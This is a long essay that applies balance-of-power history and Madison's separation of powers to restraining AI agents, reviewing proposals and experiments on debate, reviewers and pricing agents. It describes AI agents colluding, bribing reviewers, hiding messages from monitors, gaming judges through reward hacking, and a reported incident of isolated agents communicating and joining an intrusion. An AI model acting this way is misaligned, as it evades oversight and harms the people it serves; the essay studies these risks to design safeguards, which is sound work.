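The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that the practice of allying against the strongest state was at least as old as the Greek cities. His essay *Of the Balance of Power* (1752) describes how Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won a great victory at Leuctra, then switched to Sparta's side. The Athenians claimed to be acting out of generosity, but Hume thought they were jealous of the winner. He compared this to ostracism, the Athenian practice of banishing citizens who had become too prominent. Whether the motive was envy or prudence, every leading power in Greece soon faced an alliance against it, often joined by its former friends.

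Kenneth Waltz turned this pattern into a general theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumes only that states want to survive and that no government protects them. A state that ignores a growing rival risks losing land or independence, so the states that last are mostly those that respond. Each may hope to dominate the others, but all resist domination for their own safety. A balance results even if no state wants one, much as a market price results from sellers who would all like to charge more. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) quotes a later remark by Waltz that in international politics "success leads to failure".

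Stephen Walt amended the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threats, and that the threat a state poses depends on its strength and also on how close it is, how well its forces can attack and how aggressive it seems. He examined 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states allied against a threatening power far more often than they joined it. His amendment also explains why western Europe allied with the United States after 1945. The Americans were richer and stronger than the Soviet Union, but the Soviet army was in the middle of Germany. However, a researcher who already knows which state provoked an alliance can easily find reasons to call that state threatening.

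### Three states and the partitions of Poland

Suppose three states have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and the stronger side wins any war. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the strongest cannot conquer one neighbour if the other comes to help. If the strengths are 7, 2 and 1, the two weaker states have only 3 between them, so an alliance cannot save them. Weaker states therefore have to start balancing against a stronger one before it has more than half of the total strength.

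Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, studies three systems of three powers, including China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. But when one power suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race to prey on it.

If three states have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, the two strongest can also divide the weakest. An equal split would leave them with 6.5 and 5.5. The smaller of the two would then face a stronger neighbour with no possible ally left, so it should hold out for two of the three units. That division would balance the two remaining states at 6 each, but it would destroy the third.

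Poland's neighbours made bargains of this kind three times. Before the first, in 1772, Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed enough to consider fighting Russia. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia reduced its demands on the Ottomans and all three powers took land from Poland, which had not been a party to the war. Poland lost almost a third of its territory, but the balance of power among the three changed little because each of them gained something.

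A treaty did not protect the Poles either. Prussia promised in 1790 to defend them, and in May 1791 they adopted a constitution with separate legislative, executive and judicial powers. Russia invaded the following year, Prussia refused to help the Poles, and in 1793 Russia and Prussia both took more Polish land. They and Austria divided the rest in 1795, and Poland did not regain its independence until 1918. Poland's neighbours continued to watch one another closely but still colluded at its expense, like the president and legislature in the budget example based on Persson and colleagues, who collude to take more from the voters.

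### The record in Europe

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany. The political scientist Jack Levy reports in *Research Summary* (2022) that he and William Thompson examined the last five centuries and found that great powers generally balanced against any state that threatened to dominate the continent.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found a different pattern at sea. When one state had a larger share of the world's naval power, coalitions against it became rarer and smaller, and great powers formed more and larger alliances with the leading sea power than against it. *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a blog post about the article, reprints a passage explaining why. A large army can cross a border, seize land and depose a government. The leading sea powers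 (successively the Netherlands, Britain and the United States) had smaller armies and mostly wanted markets. Other great powers might resent their terms of trade, but they feared invasion much more.

This supports Walt's version of the theory over one based on strength alone. It also helps explain why no great-power alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War, when it had no equal. Rivals evidently tolerate a good deal of power in another state if they don't expect that state to take what they value most.

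The historian Paul Schroeder doubted that balancing was normal even in Europe. In a 1994 article, he argued that threatened states had often tried to hide, for example by declaring neutrality, or had joined the stronger side. The wars against revolutionary France and Napoleon offer many examples. Prussia made peace with France in April 1795, partly to free its army for the last division of Poland. It stayed neutral until 1806, when Napoleon crushed it within weeks. Bavaria fought on Napoleon's side in 1805. Austria's emperor gave Napoleon his daughter in marriage in 1810, and Austria sent troops for the invasion of Russia two years later.

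France's enemies needed seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815 to defeat it for good. Napoleon's defeat arguably shows that rivalry can restrain a state, but several of the states that beat him had earlier helped him when it suited them.

Schweller adds that states join the stronger side for gain. Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940, when France was already collapsing, because Mussolini wanted a share of the spoils. Waltz's theory assumes that states mainly seek safety, and it works less well for a state that wants more territory and sees a chance to get it easily.

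### The record outside Europe

Scholars devised balance-of-power theory to explain Europe, so European history cannot show whether it applies elsewhere. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, therefore brought together eight case studies of other systems, including the ancient Middle East, India, China and the Americas before and after European conquest. They asked whether states balanced against a rising power, and whether systems usually had several leading powers or only one.

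The studies cover more than 2,000 years. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, conclude that the results are inconsistent with any general tendency towards balance. Domination by one state was common. *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), a reader's summary of the book, reports that balancing occurred "only about half of the time".

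In the ancient Middle East, weaker states allied against Assyria but did not stay united. In 853 BC about a dozen rulers, including the kings of Damascus and Israel, fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar and seem to have halted it. In the 730s Damascus and Israel attacked Judah, apparently to force it into another alliance against Assyria. Judah's king responded by paying Assyria to attack Damascus and Israel. Assyria destroyed both kingdoms within about fifteen years, and Judah had to pay it tribute.

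From 318 BC, China's Warring States also formed alliances against Qin, the strongest of them. These alliances repeatedly collapsed, partly because Qin offered their members separate deals. In 284 BC several states, including Qin, joined a war that ruined Qi, the eastern state best placed to resist Qin. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another.

Hui (2005), in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*, disputes that Europe was destined for checks and balances and that China, through a preference for unity, was destined for a single ruler. Both regions began with many competing states, and she looks to how rulers raised armies and divided their enemies to explain why the outcomes differed. Levy still calls it a puzzle that balancing prevented domination in Europe but not in some other continental systems.

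### Why balancing fails

An example with invented numbers shows how two of the main causes work together. Suppose the strongest state has a strength of 5 and each of its four neighbours has 2. Any three neighbours can stop it, so each would prefer to stay at home while the other three fight. If two stay at home, the other two have only 4 and lose. Suppose the winner then absorbs one of the losers. If it gains all of that neighbour's strength, it has 7, and the three remaining states, with 6, can no longer stop it. If holding the conquered land takes as much strength as the land adds, the winner still has 5, and the three remaining states can stop it if they all fight.

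States that relied on others to oppose a shared rival were a familiar problem by Hume's time. He complained that Britain was so eager to oppose France that its allies counted on British forces as their own and refused reasonable peace terms. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would do the most to stop Germany.

Poor information delays resistance further. When Hannibal of Carthage invaded Italy in 218 BC, the winner was likely to dominate the Mediterranean, yet Hume finds that hardly any ruler seemed alarmed. Philip V of Macedon stayed neutral until he saw Hannibal winning, then allied with him. Several Greek states later helped Rome against Philip, whom they had more immediate reason to fear. Walt would expect them to balance against the nearest threat, but doing so helped Rome, a more distant power, to conquer them by 146 BC.

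Hume's exception is Hiero, king of Syracuse. Although he was Rome's ally, he sent help to Carthage when its mercenaries rebelled, because he thought his safety depended on neither power being free to do as it liked.

Whether conquest replaces the resources it uses may matter most, because it determines whether early mistakes can be corrected. Qin's efficient officials could tax and conscript a conquered population. Hume thought that large empires eventually undermine themselves, because the nobles refuse to serve on remote frontiers and the ruler hires mercenaries, who may turn on him. He wrote that "ambition blindly labours for the destruction of the conqueror". Qin's dynasty collapsed only about fifteen years after its final conquest, but the Han dynasty soon reunited most of the country, so a lasting system of rival states did not return.

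### The realists' replies

Realists such as Waltz, who explain world politics mainly by the competition for power, reply that the theory describes a pressure on states and does not predict what each will do. Waltz held that a new balance would form eventually but could not say when, which makes the theory very hard to refute. Restraint can also come too late to help the people who need it. Rome had no rival of its own size in the Mediterranean for some five centuries.

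Realists can also say that many of the states that hid or joined the stronger side were too small to affect the outcome. This is a fair answer for Bavaria or Judah, but not for Prussia and Austria, which were great powers when they came to terms with Napoleon.

Successful balancing may leave no trace, because a ruler who expects a coalition against him may never start the war. Counting coalitions therefore underestimates how much rivalry restrains states. But the cases in which one state came to dominate still count as failures of balancing, since that state's ruler was evidently not deterred.

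In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Nexon reviews four books and thinks that at most a weak version of balance-of-power theory can survive. He explains in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that this version separates the behaviour Waltz described from his predictions about whole systems. States often balance against each other, but one cannot infer from this that a balance of power will result. This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it gives reason to doubt that rivalry alone will prevent domination.

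### What a constitution adds

Even a successful balance among states protects less than Madison wanted. It can preserve the independence of the strongest rivals while weaker countries disappear, as Poland did. It also works largely through war or the threat of war. Hume supported British resistance to France, but he thought Britain could have had much the same peace terms in 1692, 1708 and 1743 as it accepted in 1697, 1712 and 1748. By his dates, the three wars lasted a total of 14 years longer than Britain needed to fight.

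Rival branches under a constitution risk less by losing than rival states do. A Congress that gives way to a president this year still has its seats and formal powers next year, whereas a conquered state's soldiers and taxes may go to the conqueror. Branches of government can also resist without fighting, because they can appeal to written limits, courts and a common electorate. These advantages disappear if a leader can abolish his rivals, as Chávez did when an assembly of his supporters dissolved Venezuela's Congress.

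Checks inside a state do not necessarily restrain it abroad. Polybius thought that Rome's mixed constitution had helped it to conquer its neighbours.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has studied the American union from 1787 to 1861 as something between a state and an alliance, first in a 1995 article and again in *Bounding Power* (2007). In his account, the founders feared that thirteen independent states might arm against each other as European states did, and that a single government strong enough to prevent this might oppress them. He calls institutions that guard against both dangers "negarchy".

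The states gave up the right to make treaties, and they could not keep regular troops in peacetime without Congress's consent. But they kept their militias, and the federal army was small. In *Federalist 46*, Madison estimated that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that the states could oppose it with nearly half a million. The states therefore had both the means and a motive to resist, as Madison's mechanism requires. Unlike the states of Europe, they also shared a legislature and courts that could settle their disputes.

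The union prevented large-scale war between its members for more than seventy years, but like the European balance of power, it sacrificed people who had no say in it, in this case the enslaved. When the states could no longer agree about slavery, eleven of them seceded. They already had the governments and militias to begin a civil war, and the federal army had only about 16,000 men.

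## What rivalry among AI agents would need in order to restrain them

Madison had to take politicians' ambitions as he found them, but developers can partly choose an AI agent's goals, knowledge and tools. Some writers therefore hope that AI agents could restrain one another even when people can no longer follow what the agents are doing.

### Brin's rival individuals

In a 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science fiction writer David Brin proposes rewarding AI systems for catching other AI systems cheating. He expects that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to do it. He argues that only accountability has ever curbed powerful people, and that free societies achieve it by setting their elites against each other, lawyer against lawyer and company against company.

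Rival AI agents would first have to be separate. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, rejects the three forms that he thinks most experts expect AI to take: a corporate slave, an ever-expanding blob, and a single all-powerful system. He wants a limited number of AI individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would keep an identifying core, which he calls a "soul kernel", in a particular piece of hardware, so that customers and rival systems could check whom they were dealing with. People and other AIs would refuse to do business with any system that could not prove its identity. An AI that exposed another's bad behaviour might earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

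Brin deliberately left open who would judge a disputed accusation. He had not tested any of this, and he wrote that he did not know whether it would work, only that nothing else could. He still recommended the same approach in January 2026, in Imagining the Digital Future's *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*.

His rewards could undermine the equality he asks for. An AI that wins extra processing power with each successful accusation becomes better at making the next one, much as Qin grew stronger through its conquests. Rewards that don't make an AI more capable would avoid this, but it is hard to say what else an AI would want.

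### Drexler's diverse specialists

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues more narrowly that people could put questions to many systems far more capable than themselves without those systems conspiring to deceive them. He describes advanced AI as a range of services and objects to picturing it as a single mind that pursues its own goals. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* summarises his argument that collusion becomes harder as the participants grow more numerous and as their knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. Some might be auditors, for example, and others competitors or specialists in finding weaknesses. Developers can arrange these conditions more easily among AI systems than among people, and have practical reasons to do so anyway.

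An example with invented numbers shows how much diversity matters. Suppose 20 systems review a plan with a hidden danger, and each has a 10% chance of revealing it. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of them reveals it is about 12%. If the 20 are copies that always respond alike, the probability is 90%, the same as with a single system.

Drexler says his argument does not assume any limit on the systems' intelligence. But it concerns systems that answer questions, which have fewer opportunities to act together than agents with tools and shared files. Keeping agents apart can also be difficult. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recounts how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into another company's systems. The incident does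 not refute Drexler, because those agents were taking a test and not auditing one another, but it suggests he was optimistic in saying that people can "readily" avoid collusion.

### Dividing lawmaking, execution and judging among agents

Two recent designs borrow the separation of powers. One is Ruan's (2026). *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* uses "Logic Monopoly" for an agent that plans a task, carries it out and evaluates its own work. In this design, one part of the system sets the task's limits, another does the work inside secured hardware, and a third verifies the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step.

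*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides the powers differently. Agents owned by different people propose and vote on working rules, which they write as smart contracts (programs that run automatically on a shared public record). Ordinary software carries out the contracts, and people judge the results. Every agent has an identifiable human owner, who receives the rewards and penalties it earns. People also write the highest rules, which no agent can change.

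| Proposal | Who makes the rules | Who acts | Who judges | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin | Left open | Separate AI individuals | Left open | Analogy with human institutions |
| Drexler | People | AI systems in many specialised roles | People, helped by AI critics | Argument |
| Ruan | Agents and contracts that define the task | Agents in secured hardware | Independent verifiers, then a judicial body | A case study on paper, about international payments |
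| Ruan and Zhang | Agents, under a constitution that people write | Software | People | A pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents |

Ruan's working paper had not been peer-reviewed, and he works for the foundation that promotes the blockchain his system would run on. Ruan and Zhang's experiment places agents in an economy with a limited pool of shared resources. Success there would support the design as a whole. Showing that the division of powers contributed to that success would require a comparison group with the same owners and penalties but no separate branches.

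AgentCity separates powers without relying much on Madison's mechanism. Software has no ambition, so it will not take over the legislature's work, but it will not resist a bad rule either. The agents compete for tasks and can lose money and reputation, yet none of them gains by defending the legislature against another branch. Ruan and Zhang expect good behaviour mainly because each agent answers to its owner, and they assume most owners are reasonable. That assumption is weaker if a few companies own most of the agents.

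### Why agents might bargain with each other instead

Drexler's critics reply that systems much more capable than people would notice if they could all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, and might find a way to cooperate that the designers had not thought of. Different goals would not prevent this. If one system wants as many factories as possible and another wants telescopes, both may get more by taking land and electricity from people and dividing them than by warning people about each other. Only directly opposed goals would rule out every bargain, and developers cannot yet specify a system's goals that precisely.

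Agents still have reasons to distrust such a deal. The stronger partner may turn on the weaker one afterwards, so the weaker one might be safer siding with people. In the budget model of Persson and colleagues, the same kind of distrust between officials protected the voters. But advanced agents might overcome it if they can inspect each other's code or predict each other's choices better than politicians can.

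A balance of power among agents can also hold without protecting people. The agents could keep any one of them from dominating and still divide up the resources that people need, as Poland's neighbours divided up Poland.

Giving agents more to gain from peaceful dealings with people might help. Salib and Goldstein (2026) model relations between humans and AIs under present law as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though conflict would harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations do, so that AIs gain more from peace. An agent with property would have more to lose by joining a coalition against people. It could also use that property to bribe its reviewer, so the same reform could make collusion easier.

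### What would satisfy Madison's conditions

1. The agents have distinct goals. A developer who tells one copy of a model to write code and another to criticise it has given them different instructions, but the copies share the same training and probably the same blind spots. Training separate models for opposed results would come closer, for example by scoring one on the software it delivers and the other on the faults it proves. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that agents built on the same model are more likely to settle on the same strategy without communicating.

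2. Exposing another agent's overreach pays. The reward has to be something the agent actually pursues. Madison could assume that a senator wanted influence, but rewards during training shape a model's behaviour without guaranteeing that it will want rewards afterwards. Developers who succeed in making an agent want resources have also created an ambition that somebody must restrain.

3. The rival can block the act as well as report it. A warning in a log that nobody reads is not a veto. A payment system could require a second agent's approval before money moves, or freeze a suspect transaction until a person looks at it. AgentCity includes automatic freezes of this kind. If every agent can stop every other, though, the group may do little useful work.

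4. The rivals have comparable capability. A reviewer has to understand what it is reviewing. Some work is easier to check than to do, such as a formal mathematical proof, so a weaker agent can sometimes restrain a stronger one. It is much less likely to notice a flaw that the stronger agent has hidden on purpose.

5. No single developer or operator can retrain or replace every rival. Otherwise a company can remove a troublesome reviewer with its next update, just as a president can dismiss a commissioner. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team improving an agent's performance should not also control the thresholds for detecting collusion. Separate teams still answer to the same management, so reviewers from an independent organisation would be safer, provided that the company cannot choose or dismiss them.

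6. Collusion costs more than it pays. Competition authorities achieve this partly through leniency, which means letting the first member of a cartel to confess escape punishment. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck maker MAN, which revealed a European price-fixing cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A platform could offer agents the same bargain, and could also restrict private messages and change which agents work together. Penalties mean little to an agent that its owner can copy or restart under a new name, so they need to fall on the owner or on something as hard to replace as Brin's hardware core.

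7. The agents finally depend on people. People must be able to cut off an agent's money, tools or computing power without another agent's permission. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, rely on this kind of control in what they call a "Madisonian Architecture". They treat AI as a fourth power in society, beside people, the state and businesses. People can refuse to use it, states can ban it or shut it down, and companies can limit its capabilities. The balance they describe is between AI and the rest of society, so it does not depend on agents restraining one another.

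The last condition is awkward for Brin, who turned to rivalry because he expected people to fall behind. But people would not have to follow everything, because they could learn where to look from one agent's accusation, as they can from a court ruling against a president. They would still need to understand enough to decide which agent was right.

### A reviewer that gains by finding fault

Many systems already use one agent to review another's work. If the reviewer is only following an instruction, and finding a fault makes no difference to it, this is a division of labour. The reviewer may still work well, as a conscientious judge does, but Madison's mechanism requires that it benefit more from exposing a real fault than from letting one pass.

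Suppose an agent has taken computing time without permission and offers its reviewer a share worth 10 to keep quiet. An independent audit has a 20% chance of exposing the deal. If it does, the reviewer gets nothing from the deal and loses 20. Colluding is therefore worth 4 on average (80% of 10, minus 20% of 20).

The reviewer loses 6 by reporting, 1 from the work itself and 5 from the offender's refusal to cooperate in future. Suppose the people in charge confirm 80% of true reports and give a reward for each one they confirm. Reporting is then worth 80% of the reward, minus 6, which is more than 4 once the reward exceeds 12.5. With no reward, the reviewer will report only if its training makes it obey against its own interest.

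| Chance that an audit exposes the deal | Average value of colluding | Reward above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 4 | 12.5 |
| 40% | −2 | 7.5 |

Better auditing reduces the reward needed, so rivalry works best alongside some independent means of detection. The reward must also rise with the bribe. If the offender offers 29 instead of 10, and an audit still has a 20% chance of exposing the deal, the reward must exceed 31.5.

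The critics' argument is strongest when agents conspire to take over. If one agent bribes another with computing time to keep quiet, people can probably offer more for reporting it. But they may have nothing to offer that is worth more than a share in control of everything people own. Rewards for reporting therefore seem better suited to catching ordinary misconduct early, before any group of agents could hope to take over. This might still prevent a takeover if agents have to commit smaller offences first to gain the means for one.

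### How rewards invite false accusations

The reviewer can also accuse an agent that has done nothing wrong, and the people in charge confirm 30% of false reports. With a reward of 12.5, the reviewer gains 3.75 on average from a false report and loses 6, so it has no reason to lie. With a reward of 31.5, which was needed to beat a large bribe, the average gain rises to about 9.5, and the reviewer ends up about 3.5 better off by accusing an innocent agent.

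A penalty for rejected reports can correct this. If the reviewer loses 10 whenever a report fails, the reward must rise from 31.5 to 34, because the penalty also falls on the 20% of true reports that nobody confirms. A false report then loses the reviewer 2.8 on average. The penalty works only because people confirm true reports much more often than false ones. If they confirmed both equally often, any reward large enough to outweigh the bribe would also make lying profitable.

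Telling the two apart may be difficult. Idowu and colleagues point out that a human whistleblower can hand over emails and other documents, whereas an AI agent may offer only a summary or a probability that nobody can easily check. Full records of agents' messages and actions would help, but less so against agents that hide messages in ordinary text or fall into the same pattern without explicit agreement. An agent that doesn't represent itself as colluding also can't confess to it.

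Agents could collude to collect the rewards. Suppose a report has an 80% chance of succeeding, and the offender loses 20 if it does. If the reward is 31.5, two agents can stage an offence, report it and share the proceeds, since the expected reward of 25.2 is more than the expected penalty of 16. If the reward is 12.5, the expected reward is only 10 and the scheme loses money. Idowu and colleagues therefore advise setting rewards high enough to break up collusion but not so high that reporting becomes the most profitable activity in the system.

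A reviewer that gains by finding fault has to become good at thinking about deception, and that skill would help it deceive. A developer who wants agents to watch one another must decide whether the extra detection is worth that risk.

### Törnberg's principles

In November 2026, Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam proposed seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents, drawing on research into how human institutions sustain cooperation and correct errors. He applied the principles to a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are agents.

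| Törnberg's principle | Application to science | Nearest condition in Madison's mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they all use | Operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review others | A reward for checking, whether or not it finds a fault |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their role only if they perform well, and independent appeals can overturn them | Power to block |
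| Different functions stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound separately from whether it is important | Separation of powers itself |
| Judgements are diverse and independent | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families | Distinct agents, with no single developer behind them all |
| Criticism leads to correction | The journal rewards replications and substantive challenges | A reward for exposing faults |
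| People set the direction | People choose research goals and acceptable risks | Final dependence on people |
| Rules change with experience | Researchers compare groups of agents under different rules | None |

Requiring review is the weakest substitute for ambition, because an agent can comply with a polite, superficial report. Rewards for successful challenges are closer to what Madison had in mind. Diversity serves a somewhat different purpose for Törnberg, who mainly wants to stop agents from repeating the same mistakes. Two honest reviewers with different training would satisfy him, but they might have no reason to resist each other.

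None of the seven principles requires rivals of comparable capability or directly makes collusion unprofitable. Törnberg does expect agents to exploit the rules. They may write reviews just to collect credits, take control of the editorial posts, or file challenges for strategic reasons. Open records may help agents coordinate as well as help people watch them. Like Ruan and Zhang, he holds human operators responsible, because their agents are too easy to copy or replace to be held responsible themselves.

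Törnberg runs a journal of this kind, MoltJournal, which applies five of the principles. He does not claim that it has shown they work. He treats the principles as hypotheses, because institutions built for people may affect agents quite differently, and he proposes testing them by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules.

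## What experiments with groups of AI agents show about mutual restraint

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) have already run an experiment much like the one Törnberg proposes. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, they organised AI agents along the lines of seven historical governments and gave each arrangement the same tasks. They also tested a single agent working alone.

### Seven governments compared

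In the Tang China version, one agent plans, another can send the plan back for revision, and six "ministries" carry it out at the same time. The United States version has five reviewers in sequence, and a rejection by any of them ends the task. In the Athenian version, seven agents vote. The Edo version, based on Japan under the shoguns, divides the work among agents that need no approval. The other three versions pass work down a chain of command.

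The table shows average scores, in per cent, on 23 short office tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars.

| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31 | 22 | 64 |
| Qin-Han China (chain) | 80 | 30 | 65 |
| Soviet Union (chain) | 62 | 9 | 63 |
| Mongol Empire (chain) | 59 | 67 | 46 |
| Tang China (one reviewer) | 88 | 22 | 27 |
| United States (five reviewers) | 43 | 13 | 51 |
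| Edo Japan (parallel work) | 84 | 12 | 88 |
| Athens (voting) | 68 | 13 | 58 |

A different arrangement came first on each model. Review helped only when the model could satisfy the reviewer. On Kimi, the Tang reviewer rejected some plans 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps without approval. On a second set of 104 longer tasks, the gaps were much smaller. A chain of command did best on all three models, and the American arrangement came last on two.

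These scores measure task success and are weak evidence about restraint. A veto leaves the task undone whether the plan it stops is harmful or good, and ordinary office work contains few plans that deserve a veto. The agents also had no interests of their own to defend, so Fei and colleagues tested a division of tasks. They ran each combination of model, arrangement and task set only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

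Rules can change what a group of agents achieves, though. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had the same artificial buyers and sellers trade under five sets of market rules. They realised 88.6% of the possible gains from trade under the best rules and 56.4% under the worst.

### Separated duties and enforced rules

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system that comes closer to testing restraint, because one of its agents looks for fabrication. One agent drafts a document, another checks its claims against the sources, and a third, which the software prevents from opening the sources, judges the argument. Over 474 small projects, the checking agent classed 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69% of the projects, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision. When one assignment was impossible, the drafts moved over five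 rounds from invented material towards a refusal with suggestions for other work.

Waites had no control group, so a single agent told to revise its own draft four times might have improved as much. Every agent also used the same model family, Claude 4.5. The 52% figure comes from the checking agent's own judgments, and it doesn't show how often they were wrong. That agent had nothing to gain or lose by catching fabrications, so this too is a division of tasks.

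Good behaviour in such a system could come from the agents or from the rules around them. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tried to separate the two in a simulated mining settlement. A central ledger checks every attempted act against the settlement's actual state and rejects invalid ones. The researchers kept these rules fixed while they disabled parts of the agents' programming, reset agents mid-task, replaced them with a language model and fed them false information.

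The amount of work the agents completed varied widely, but five guarantees held in every run. For example, the ledger never accepted the same work twice or a false claim that a job was finished. Agents that believed a planted falsehood wasted about 900 actions per run, and the ledger rejected all 5,455 resulting attempts.

Marsden and colleagues also kept the same agents and changed how a tribunal handled evidence about sabotage in the mine. Without a rule that preserved what a warning sign had replaced, the tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 verdicts. With the rule, it did so in four. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward agents for accusing one another, since such rewards work only if someone can tell true accusations from false ones.

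The agents in this settlement were not rivals, however, and the ledger, like AgentCity's software, has no ambition. Each test of altered agents had only three runs per condition. Marsden and colleagues also say that no capable agent looked for a way around the rules, the behavior a developer would most need to know about.

### Debate before a judge

Debate gives agents directly opposed aims. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems defend different answers to a question, and a judge who may know much less than either picks the winner. Each system therefore has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Waites recounts an early test in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels from an image of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing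 agents chose the pixels.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews results with language models and finds them mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but was less reliable when they had no such advantage. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate led to more accurate judgements on contested factual claims than a single AI adviser, with each type of judge.

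In experiments by Carro and colleagues, 507 human judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser made no significant difference.

Weaker AI models gained less from judging debates. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a mistaken minority switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which supports the advice to use reviewers with different training.

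Both debaters in these experiments were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each defended an assigned statement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that other debate experiments also assign positions. Their instructions made the two debaters opponents, but neither received a reward for winning.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for winning. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. A model trained this way without an opponent tends to learn "reward hacking", which here means producing wrong answers that the judge accepts. They therefore added a critic that argued against each solution. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

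Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy held up under debate as training continued but declined without the critic. Debate also did better when the model was prompted to misbehave. This is consistent with Madison's argument, since the incentive mattered even when the agent began with bad instructions.

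The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain real faults. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, an example of how rewards can invite false accusations.

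This experiment comes closer to Madison's mechanism than the others, but it leaves out the temptation to collude, because whatever the solver gains from the judge's votes, the critic loses. One model also plays both roles, and the critic can try to persuade the judge but cannot block anything itself.

### Sellers that stop competing

Rival sellers can all gain by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two agents running a small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model set prices for 300 rounds without talking to each other. Each unit cost them $1. The price would be about $1.47 under full competition and about $1.93 under a monopoly. The last column shows how much of the extra profit available to a monopoly the agents earned.

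| Instructions or conditions | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Same, told that their behaviour is monitored | $1.62 | 28% |
| Same, told that their thoughts are monitored | $1.72 | 44% |
| Same, told that both are monitored | $1.57 | 28% |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| Maximise profit, with another agent imposing fines | $1.64 | 39% |

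Telling the agents that someone was monitoring them seemed to reduce collusion a little, but the margins of error overlap. Telling them to avoid collusion made customers worse off, because the average price rose almost to the monopoly level. Profits still fell because the agents priced badly. The same instruction worked better on GPT-5.4, so the failure may be partly due to the small model.

The agent that imposed fines is especially relevant because it had real power over the sellers. It made little difference, but it was the same model as the sellers in another role, and the design gave it no stake in lower prices.

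Reading the agents' written reasoning did not reveal the collusion either. By altering the model's internal processing, the experimenters could move the sellers from near-perfect competition to heavy collusion, but an AI judge that read the sellers' reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and similarly concluded that monitoring their reasoning is not enough by itself.

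High prices do not prove that agents have a working cartel, because a weak model might set prices badly on its own. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by whether sellers punish a rival who undercuts them. The harm to customers is the same either way, but the remedy may differ, since a stronger model would fix poor pricing and might be worse at resisting collusion.

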